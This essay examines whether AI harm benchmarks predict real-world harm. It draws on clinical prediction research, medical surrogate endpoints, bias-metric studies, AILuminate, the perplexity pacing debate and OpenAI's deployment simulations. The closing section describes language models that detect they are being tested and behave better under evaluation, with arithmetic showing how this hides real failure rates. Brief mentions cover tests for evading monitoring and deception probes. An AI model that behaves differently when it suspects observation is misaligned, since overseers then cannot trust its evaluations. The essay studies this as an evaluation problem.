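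Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formula doesn't even need carefully chosen weights. In one example, the University of Oregon admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated only 0.19 with the ratings faculty later gave them. An equally weighted sum of the students' test scores, undergraduate grades and college quality had a correlation of 0.48. People still had to choose these three measures and know that higher was better for each. The sum combined them better than the committee did, partly because it treats every applicant the same way, while a committee may give grades more weight on one day than on another.

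This favours a harm benchmark over an expert's impression from an afternoon with a chatbot. But Meehl and Dawes could tell which method was better only because someone had recorded what happened to the patients and students. Similar records exist for some AI harms. A face recognition match is either the right person or the wrong one, and a security researcher can check whether code has a flaw. When a chatbot gives a distressed teenager bad advice, though, usually nobody records what the teenager does next. Researchers can compare a benchmark's scores with human ratings, but those ratings are also judgments, not records of outcomes. For such harms, the older research supports the claim that a fixed rule will be more consistent than an expert, but not that it will be more accurate. Separate evidence is needed to show that a benchmark tracks real harm.

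### Rankings travel better than scores

A school that reads a benchmark result wants to know how a system will perform in its own classrooms, where pupils will type different requests. The best evidence that results carry over comes from image recognition. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for two well-known benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures with new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet pictures, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

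*Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, connects this result with the work of the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Hardt argues that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning because they produce stable rankings, which often hold across datasets and tasks. *Position* agrees about the rankings but calls specific accuracy figures "essentially meaningless", on the grounds that small random fluctuations easily sway them. That goes too far, because an accuracy figure is meaningful, though only for the set of pictures that produced it. With thousands of test pictures, luck would typically move a score by less than one point, so a fall of 11 points must have had a more systematic cause, such as slightly harder pictures.

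A shorter test can also produce nearly the same ranking. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) describes an 899-question exam for language models and re-ranks the top ten models on repeated random draws of half the questions. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 minus twice the share of pairs that change order), averaged 0.89, which means two or three of the 45 pairs swapped places on average. The top model stayed first in 94 percent of the draws. According to the paper, though, the exam can't separate models less than about 2 percentage points apart. Every half also came from the same exam, so the result doesn't show that an exam written by someone else would rank the models the same way.

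*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of models that make predictions from tables of data, uses a tougher check: how well would a ranking from one sample of datasets match a ranking from a second, independent sample? Its rankings from 108 datasets come close to what an unlimited supply would give, assuming the new datasets are of the same general kind as the old ones. Under different conditions, another model may win. *PhysicsBench* notes that on tabular data, one type of model leads when there is plenty of training data and another when there is very little.

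Two things limit how far this evidence applies to harm. First, all of it comes from tests of capability. A company that has trained its chatbot heavily against hate speech may have neglected financial advice, so a ranking on one harm may not carry over to another. Second, and more seriously, *Position* cites research showing that rankings are stable only when all the models have been trained on the same data. Companies that sell chatbots do not share training data, and one of them may have trained on the test. The school can put some trust in a large gap between two chatbots, especially if a second benchmark shows it too, but it shouldn't assume that commercial rankings are as stable as those of the image models.

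Even a stable ranking doesn't show how much safer one chatbot is than another. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about capability, where a higher score suggests that a model is better without showing how many times better. A ranking is enough for a school that has to pick one of two chatbots, but not for a school that is also considering having neither.

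### AILuminate, a shared test of harmful replies

AILuminate is an attempt to give buyers and regulators a common test of chatbots. MLCommons, a non-profit that also runs benchmarks of computing speed, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which covers 12 categories of hazard:

- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
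- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
- intellectual property, privacy and defamation
- hate, sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or the law

A tester sends the chatbot written prompts designed to draw out a bad reply. Several language models trained for the task then assess whether each reply violates a published standard, and people rate a small share of the replies to check the models' assessments. The chatbot receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each hazard. A school could therefore look first at the grades for self-harm and sexual content, and a bank at the grade for financial advice. The grades leave out detail, but small differences in scores mean little, so this is probably an advantage for readers who are not experts.

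MLCommons gives developers a set of practice prompts but hides the prompts used in the real test, so that developers can't train their chatbots on them. But outsiders also can't inspect or rerun the hidden prompts, so they have to trust MLCommons instead of the company selling the chatbot. Many of the benchmark's contributors work for companies with a stake in the results, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. The working group was open to anyone, and the standard is public, so critics can at least challenge the definitions.

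Version 1.0 tests general-purpose chatbots, in text and in US English, with one prompt and one reply at a time. Ghosh and colleagues state that it excludes hazards that emerge during a long conversation and the cumulative effects of repeated use. Dependence on a chatbot is one such effect, so even an Excellent grade doesn't rule it out. The 12 hazards don't include unequal treatment of different groups either, although Ghosh and colleagues discuss bias as a possible addition. They also write that no evaluation system can guarantee safety, but a company that advertises its grade has no obvious reason to repeat that caveat.

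### Equal refusal rates can hide unequal exposure

Most safety benchmarks report a proportion, such as the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79 percent) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions, typically reported without confidence intervals. Yu and colleagues object to calling such a proportion the probability of unsafe behaviour, because it depends on which prompts the testers wrote. If a benchmark has 100 prompts about self-harm and 100 about sexual content, its overall score gives the two topics equal weight, but real users may ask about one a hundred times as often as the other.

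They propose multiplying the rate at which the chatbot fails to refuse by the share of real queries that fall into the category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The result estimates the share of all queries in which a user asks for something in the category and the chatbot does not refuse. The example takes refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The model tested was Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in March 2024, so the figures illustrate the method and don't measure how safe current chatbots are. Two of the four printed results do not match their inputs, so the last column of this table gives recalculated values for all four.

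| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result, per million queries | Recalculated, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 11,500 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 1,200 | 9,014 |

After the correction, sexual content gets past the model about six times as often as violence, whereas the printed version has violence getting past almost ten times as often as sexual content. The main point of Yu and colleagues still holds, because refusal rates that all lie between 80 and 98 percent still produce frequencies that differ by a factor of about 800. Their mistake is also a small example of Bueno de Mesquita's argument, since they printed the inputs and the formula, and any reader with a calculator can find and fix the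 error.

The adjustment can also separate two chatbots with equal benchmark scores. Suppose chatbot A refuses 90 percent of requests about violence and 80 percent of requests for sexual content, while chatbot B does the reverse, so both average 85 percent. With WildChat's prevalence figures, A fails to refuse about 12,650 times per million queries and B about 7,510 times. The school should prefer B if its pupils resemble WildChat's users, but A if they ask about violence more often than about sex.

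The method's dependence on local use is its main weakness as well as its attraction. The people who talked to ChatGPT for WildChat may not want the same things as schoolchildren, and their habits will have changed since. The formula also assumes that the benchmark's prompts are about as hard to refuse as real ones, and that every failure is equally bad. Self-harm would be the larger problem in the table only if each failure did about 820 times as much damage as a failure on sexual content. Some people would accept that ratio and others wouldn't, but they can at least see from the arithmetic what they disagree about. Benchmarks seldom help people judge severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and that only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

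### Perplexity as one number for everyone

In late 2026 the two leading American AI companies argued publicly over whether the whole industry could use one number. The number measures capability and not harm, but the argument shows why people want a common yardstick and how it can go wrong. When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average surprise over the N tokens of a test text:

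log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a model that predicts well has a low score. Companies usually calculate this score after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. On November 22, Pachocki (2026) proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

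Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, as part of a plan to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

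OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models, and within two days *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) had used them to find that log-perplexity was falling seven times as fast as before. It had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. Outsiders could not have worked this out from general assurances about the pace of progress. They could also question the finding. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the change might be an artefact of the measurement, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

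Companies' scores can't yet be compared fairly. OpenAI's test text comes from its own private code, so nobody else can run the test. The companies also divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 120. If one company divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their scores are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of letters instead would remove this difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could quite easily build a shared test set.

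On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for sharing its data but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Most importantly, it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90 but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

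Independent evidence suggests this gap matters a great deal. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best downloadable models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov regards as far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

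The other two drawbacks Kaplan sees concern how companies would respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that assigns the letter Z zero probability has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan also expects a cap on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

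Larsen and colleagues prefer other ways of slowing AI down, but they still think that a perplexity limit would do some good if a reasonable third party enforced it, and that companies could improve the standard later. Kaplan would combine loss with a measure of the finished model's general capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors checking the results inside the companies. This combination would describe a model better than any single number, but it would be harder to use as a limit, because a model could pass on one measure and fail on another, and the companies would have to agree in advance which result should stop them.

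## When a measurable harm predicts one that cannot be scored

The third claim in the defence is that some measurable harms rise and fall with harms that are hard to measure. If so, an evaluator who scores only the first kind still learns something about the second. If models that flatter more also tended to have more dependent users, a company could run a quick flattery test before each release and treat a bad result as an early warning of dependence. Psychologists use the term "predictive validity" for how well a score forecasts a later outcome.

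Researchers have often found that short artificial tests of AI predict very little about its behaviour in more realistic settings, though tests built from real conversations have done better. Despite these mixed results, the claim that a measurable harm predicts one that cannot be scored sounds plausible for almost any pair of harms, since a careless company will probably be careless about many things.

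### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would come from comparing systems' scores with later outcomes for their users. Researchers could run the flattery test on ten chatbots, randomly assign volunteers to use one of them for a year, and then interview the volunteers to find out how many struggle to make decisions without it. Without random assignment, flattery and dependence could be correlated even if flattery did no harm, because lonely people may both prefer flattering chatbots and be more likely to depend on any chatbot.

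The result would still be uncertain, because each chatbot supplies only one pair of figures. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two figures have no straight-line relationship. If the researchers observed a correlation of 0.7 across ten chatbots, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.92. Recruiting more volunteers would hardly narrow that range, but adding more chatbots would.

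The study also requires someone to measure dependence, which the flattery test was supposed to make unnecessary. Evaluators who rely on the claim therefore still have to study the harder harm. At best they can study it less often, because one slow study could justify several years of quick tests, until chatbots change so much that someone has to repeat the study.

Researchers who can't wait a year could look for a shared cause instead. Suppose companies train their chatbots on users' thumbs-up ratings, and users reward both replies that flatter them and replies that invite them to keep talking. The training would produce both flattery and dependence, which would make the correlation between them more believable. But the correlation might no longer hold if a company told its chatbot to stop praising people, because the flattery score would improve while the invitations to keep talking continued.

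### Two strong correlations can add up to none

Often nobody has compared a test directly with the harm, and the argument runs through something in between. One study finds that a benchmark correlates 0.7 with expert ratings, and another finds that expert ratings correlate 0.7 with real harm. It is tempting to conclude that the benchmark must correlate with harm fairly well. In fact the correlation could be zero. If the two known correlations are r₁ and r₂, the third can lie anywhere in this range:

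r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

With 0.7 for both, this is 0.49 ± 0.51, or from −0.02 to 1.00.

A benchmark can correlate with expert ratings that correlate with harm and still not predict harm. Suppose experts rate chatbots on two unrelated qualities, politeness and the soundness of their advice, and weight them equally. A benchmark that measures only politeness will correlate about 0.7 with the ratings. If harm depends only on bad advice, the ratings will correlate just as strongly with harm. But the benchmark can't predict harm, because politeness has nothing to do with the soundness of advice.

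This is close to the worst case. The middle of the range, 0.49, is the expected value if the benchmark had no connection with harm except through whatever the experts were rating. Someone who knows only the two correlations can't tell which case applies. The two correlations guarantee a positive correlation between the benchmark and harm only if their squares add up to more than 1. Two correlations of 0.8 guarantee at least 0.28, and two of 0.9 guarantee at least 0.62.

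Longer chains of correlations guarantee less. A typical harm benchmark relies on an AI grader agreeing with human raters, the raters agreeing with experts, and the experts' opinions tracking harm. Even if all three correlations were 0.9, which would be excellent, they would guarantee a correlation of only about 0.22 between the grader's score and the harm. Even a small study that compares scores directly with the harm may therefore be more useful than another study showing that graders agree with raters.

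### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A direct correlation has a further limitation, which doctors discovered through serious harm to patients. Drug trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as living longer. After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors gave these patients drugs that suppressed the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would save lives.

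The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and enrolled those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, so the proxy had already improved in the people who went on to take the real drug. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), which means the drugs had more than doubled the death rate.

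The correlation between extra beats and death was real. A damaged heart probably causes both, and the drugs removed the beats without repairing the heart. The drugs could also trigger fatal rhythms. Similarly, a correlation across AI models doesn't show that improving a model's score will reduce the harm. If flattering chatbots create more dependence, a company might train its chatbot to stop giving praise, and the chatbot might then hold people's attention by sharing made-up secrets. Its flattery score would improve, but dependence could get worse.

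Cancer trials have a less dramatic version of the problem. Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's tumour grows by a set amount or the patient dies. Researchers can measure it sooner than they can measure how long patients live. In their 2012 article "Progression-Free Survival: Meaningful or Simply Measurable?", Christopher Booth and Elizabeth Eisenhauer argued that a delay in tumour growth matters to patients if it helps them live longer or better, and that a trial has to show one or the other.

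The drug bevacizumab illustrates this concern. In a trial for advanced breast cancer, adding it to chemotherapy raised median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 25.2 without it, a difference that chance could explain. The US Food and Drug Administration approved this use provisionally in 2008 and required further trials. Those trials found smaller delays in tumour growth and no gain in survival, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2011.

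Medical researchers still use surrogates, but they have worked out the conditions a surrogate should meet. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the strict condition that a surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction. Suppression of irregular heartbeats failed this test badly in CAST, because patients with equally well suppressed irregular heartbeats died at different rates depending on whether they were taking a drug.

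Few surrogates can meet Prentice's condition, so researchers usually pool many trials and check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. Daniel Sargent and colleagues did this in 2005 for drugs given after colon cancer surgery, using 18 trials and about 20,900 patients. The treatments' effects on recurrence within three years closely matched their effects on survival at five years. This supports using recurrence as a surrogate for survival when testing that kind of drug in colon cancer, but it isn't evidence for doing so in breast cancer.

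To get comparable evidence, an AI developer would have to collect many changes that improved a score, such as new training data or different instructions, and find out how much each one reduced the harm. Comparing finished chatbots from different companies is a weaker test, because the companies differ in many other ways.

### Bias tests and bias in use

The closest thing to such a study in AI concerns bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language software used to represent words. Words with similar uses get similar numbers. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) checks, for example, whether male words are closer to words about careers than female words are. It is easy to run because it needs only the embeddings, not a finished product, and many researchers used it to measure progress in removing bias.

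In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether a better WEAT score led to fairer software. They deliberately raised and lowered the bias in embeddings, then trained some systems on them to work out which person a pronoun refers to and others to detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. They measured how each system's performance varied between groups, for example whether it missed more hate speech aimed at women than at men.

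Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the WEAT score and the gap in performance across hundreds of trained models. Pronoun software built on word2vec embeddings showed a moderate positive correlation, but the same software built on fastText embeddings showed none. For gender bias in Spanish hate speech detection, no version of the experiment gave a positive correlation, and one gave a negative correlation. Because the researchers changed the score deliberately, their results are stronger evidence than a comparison of existing products would have been.

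WEAT and the software tests may have been measuring different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis after matching the words in the two kinds of test. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even for pronouns, embeddings with a perfect WEAT score of 0 produced a gap of around 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, so a developer who stopped at a perfect score would have shipped a biased product.

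A test can also seem to predict harm better than it does when both are measured on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a gender bias score that had correlated strongly with bias in use when researchers calculated both from the same dataset. When the score came from a different dataset, it explained only 2.5 percent of the variation in that bias. The earlier correlation apparently depended on the shared text, and a developer can't expect users to enter the same text.

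Newer language models raise the same question in a different form, because they can write whole stories. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) started with a standard test that gives a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and measures whether a male or a female word is more likely to come next. They then asked models to do three more realistic tasks for the same 40 occupations: write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the job, describe a typical user of a product, and write an exercise for people learning English. They scored each task for three aspects of gender bias.

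Seven models had results on both the standard test and the realistic tasks. The nine rank correlations between the two ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. The model that the standard test rated least biased was not the least biased in the realistic task in any of the nine comparisons. A random pick would have been right about one time in seven.

However, the study covered only seven models. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The models, from the Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM families, are also several years old. The standard test gave a buyer no detectable help in this study, but that doesn't show it could never help anyone.

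Results on the realistic tasks didn't predict one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. If bias in bedtime stories is uncorrelated with bias in language exercises, then by the formula for chains no single test can correlate more than about 0.71 with both, however good its items are. Gender bias may be more like a collection of habits, each tied to a particular kind of writing, than a single trait of a model. Lum and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model for its intended use.

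Recent work hasn't restored confidence in the general-purpose bias score. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), whose title makes the same point about a newer pair of measures, describes a field that increasingly treats bias as a family of context-dependent measurements. The weakness of all these studies is that they compare one test with a more realistic test, without following the children who heard the stories.

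### Overt and covert racism

A test can also mislead because developers have already fixed the part of the harm it detects. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) measured racism in 12 versions of five language models in two ways. To measure overt racism, they asked the models directly about African Americans. To measure covert racism, they showed the models tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and tweets in standard American English. They then asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race.

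GPT-4's five strongest overt associations were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant, while its five strongest covert associations were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. The models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any psychologists had recorded among Americans since such studies began in 1933.

The prejudice also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. No real court works like this, but an employer might well use a language model to read applicants' writing.

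Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, to see what the training had changed. They scored how favourable each model's associations were on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Type of stereotype | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt score improved greatly, while the change in the covert score was too small to distinguish from chance. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean experiment. An obvious explanation is that the people who rate replies can see an openly racist sentence and mark it down, while a slightly worse job recommendation for someone who writes "finna" looks normal when they read it alone. Larger models also showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones, but more covert prejudice.

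A company that had tracked only the overt score would have reported great progress against racism. The report would have been accurate about what the company measured, but readers would have been wrong to treat it as evidence about hiring decisions. These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The risk remains wherever a harm has both visible and less visible forms and developers train against a visible one, and it can grow when companies are rewarded for the score.

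### General capability as a shared cause

Two harms can also rise and fall together because both depend on how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is among safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, using the direction in which models differ most. For 26 chat models, this score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 tests. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that a higher number always means a safer model.

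| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to bypass its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
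| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study mostly tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, see several safety scores go up and advertise the result as safety work. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The capability tests correlated 0.68 with one another on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as closely tied to capability as an ordinary capability test.

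*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains why this is a problem, using two conditions from psychology. Tests of the same construct should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). TruthfulQA may well agree with other tests of truthfulness, but that is weak evidence that they measure truthfulness if all of them agree just as well with a mathematics exam.

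Suppose that scores on a misconceptions test correlate 0.64 with how rarely models give bad medical advice. If both measures correlate 0.8 with capability, then capability accounts for the whole relationship, because 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64. The misconceptions test would still help a buyer choose between models, but so would any capability test. A developer who corrected the misconceptions one by one, without making the model more capable, would have no reason to expect better medical advice.

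A valid benchmark can correlate with capability, because some harms become rarer as models improve and a test of such a harm should show it. Ren and colleagues sensibly conclude that safety researchers should then focus on harms that improvements in capability alone won't fix. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random numbers would also have one.

The negative correlations matter most for the defence. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid misconceptions, rose with capability in these models (0.81), while resistance to sycophancy fell (−0.67). If the same models took both tests, the formula for chains puts the correlation between the two safety scores between −0.98 and −0.11, so models that did better on TruthfulQA must have tended to be more sycophantic. A school that picked its chatbot by TruthfulQA in 2024, hoping that one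 safety score would stand for the rest, would probably have got one more inclined to tell pupils what they wanted to hear.

That trade-off may have disappeared, because the study's strongest models were small by today's standards and developers can now train against sycophancy directly. But it still refutes the idea that harms generally rise and fall together. Anyone who uses one harm to predict another has to check whether the correlation is positive or negative, as well as how strong it is.

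### Few benchmark makers check

Most benchmarks have no evidence on whether their scores predict a harm that cannot be scored. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 percent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and some of that evidence was just an argument that the tasks resemble real ones. Only 31.2 percent compared the results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

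Even the 31.2 percent overstates how often anyone has tested predictive validity, because a more realistic setting is usually another test rather than a record of what happened to users. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers tests of both capability and harm, but predictive validity may be harder to establish for harm. Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks as often trying to measure things with contested definitions, such as "harmlessness", and a benchmark can't be shown to predict a harm that people define in different ways.

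The review also found the streetlight effect in the choice of test items. More than a quarter of the benchmarks included items chosen at least partly because the data were easy to get. Mathematics exams taken without a calculator, for example, use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on such an exam doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. A benchmark of dangerous requests copied from an online forum could have a similar flaw if people on the forum ask in ways that ordinary users don't.

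The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and when two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately. But small errors in the percentages wouldn't change the conclusion that, for most benchmarks, nobody has tested whether a good score predicts less harm.

### Forecasts from real conversations

The best evidence for the claim comes from developers who built tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI can estimate how often a new model will fail before anyone uses it. The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks it for a particular failure, such as sexual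 content or lying about having used a tool. After the release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of failure before looking at the outcomes. They also compared the method with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. In 13 cases, the real rate of a failure had changed by at least half. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while the older tests got 7 right, about as many as random guessing would.

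Thirteen cases are not many, but the failure of the older tests matters because many safety benchmarks consist of deliberately difficult prompts. Such prompts help show whether a model can fail at all, but they may be of little use for predicting whether failures will become more or less common when ordinary people use it.

Across 60 forecasts, the simulation's predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. But some failures are always far more common than others, and a forecaster who knew only which ones would also get a high correlation. A fairer test is to compare the simulation with a forecast that the new model will fail exactly as often as the last one. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure in GPT-5.4, but no better on average.

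The method did beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half. Developers most need to know about these cases, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in them, and nobody can pick them out in advance. The method seems good at warning of large changes but of little use for small ones.

The simulation's predictions can also be far off. GPT-5.4 sometimes pointlessly used its search tool as a calculator, a behavior called calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as tools that didn't behave as they do in the product. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering might fix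 much of the problem.

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones. In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced the private conversations with about 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of failure with those in real use. The overall correlation was 0.65. They also ranked the models separately for each kind of failure, which is more useful to a buyer and removes the advantage of knowing which failures are common. The rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of 0.57, far more than chance would produce.

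Forecasts of failures connected with agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks, had errors about 37 times as large as those for other failures. WildChat's contributors rarely used ChatGPT that way, so the result fits the pattern in the bias studies, where a test predicted best when it closely resembled actual use.

Sheahan and Carroll also used a model to judge replies from several companies' models to ordinary WildChat prompts, and compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in invented high-stakes situations to look for deception and similar behaviour. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the rank correlation was 0.97, which is almost suspiciously high. Everyday failures may predict dangerous ones, which would strongly support the case for prioritizing measurable harms. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary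 faults, such as making things up, so that both methods measure general quality. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, but the findings on capability are a reason to take the second seriously.

These studies show that a test can predict behaviour in deployment, but predicting behaviour is only part of predicting harm. One of the failures they track is emotional reliance, which is the closest any of this work comes to dependence. The grader checks whether a single reply breaks the rules on emotional reliance, so its result doesn't show whether the user had stopped seeing friends six months later. OpenAI could use the method to forecast how often its chatbot will encourage reliance, but someone else would still have to find out how often that encouragement leads to dependence.

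There is also some evidence that improving a realistic score improves behaviour. After safety incidents with a model used internally for long tasks, OpenAI paused its use and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that progress on these tests led to safer behaviour when the model returned to use. CAST showed the need for this kind of evidence, which concerns a change in the score and not just a difference between models. But OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring and adjusted the model's training at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the tests alone.

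### Models that suspect a test

Even in a realistic test, a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that blood tests and tumour scans do not have. According to OpenAI, this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The problem may grow, because models appear to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable.

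Suspecting a test may not change how a model behaves, but if it improves behaviour, a forecast based on test results can be far too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 2 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95 percent of test cases, the evaluator will measure a rate of about 0.2 percent. If it suspects a test in only 5 percent of real conversations, its real rate will be about 1.9 percent, almost ten times as high.

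Comparisons between models also become less reliable, because a model that is better at spotting tests will look safer than an equally dangerous rival. Since spotting tests takes some skill, the error may favour the most capable models. The correlation between score and harm could then turn negative among the systems that evaluators worry about most. The problem is smaller for older kinds of software, such as a program that guesses gender from a photograph, which cannot detect that it is being tested.

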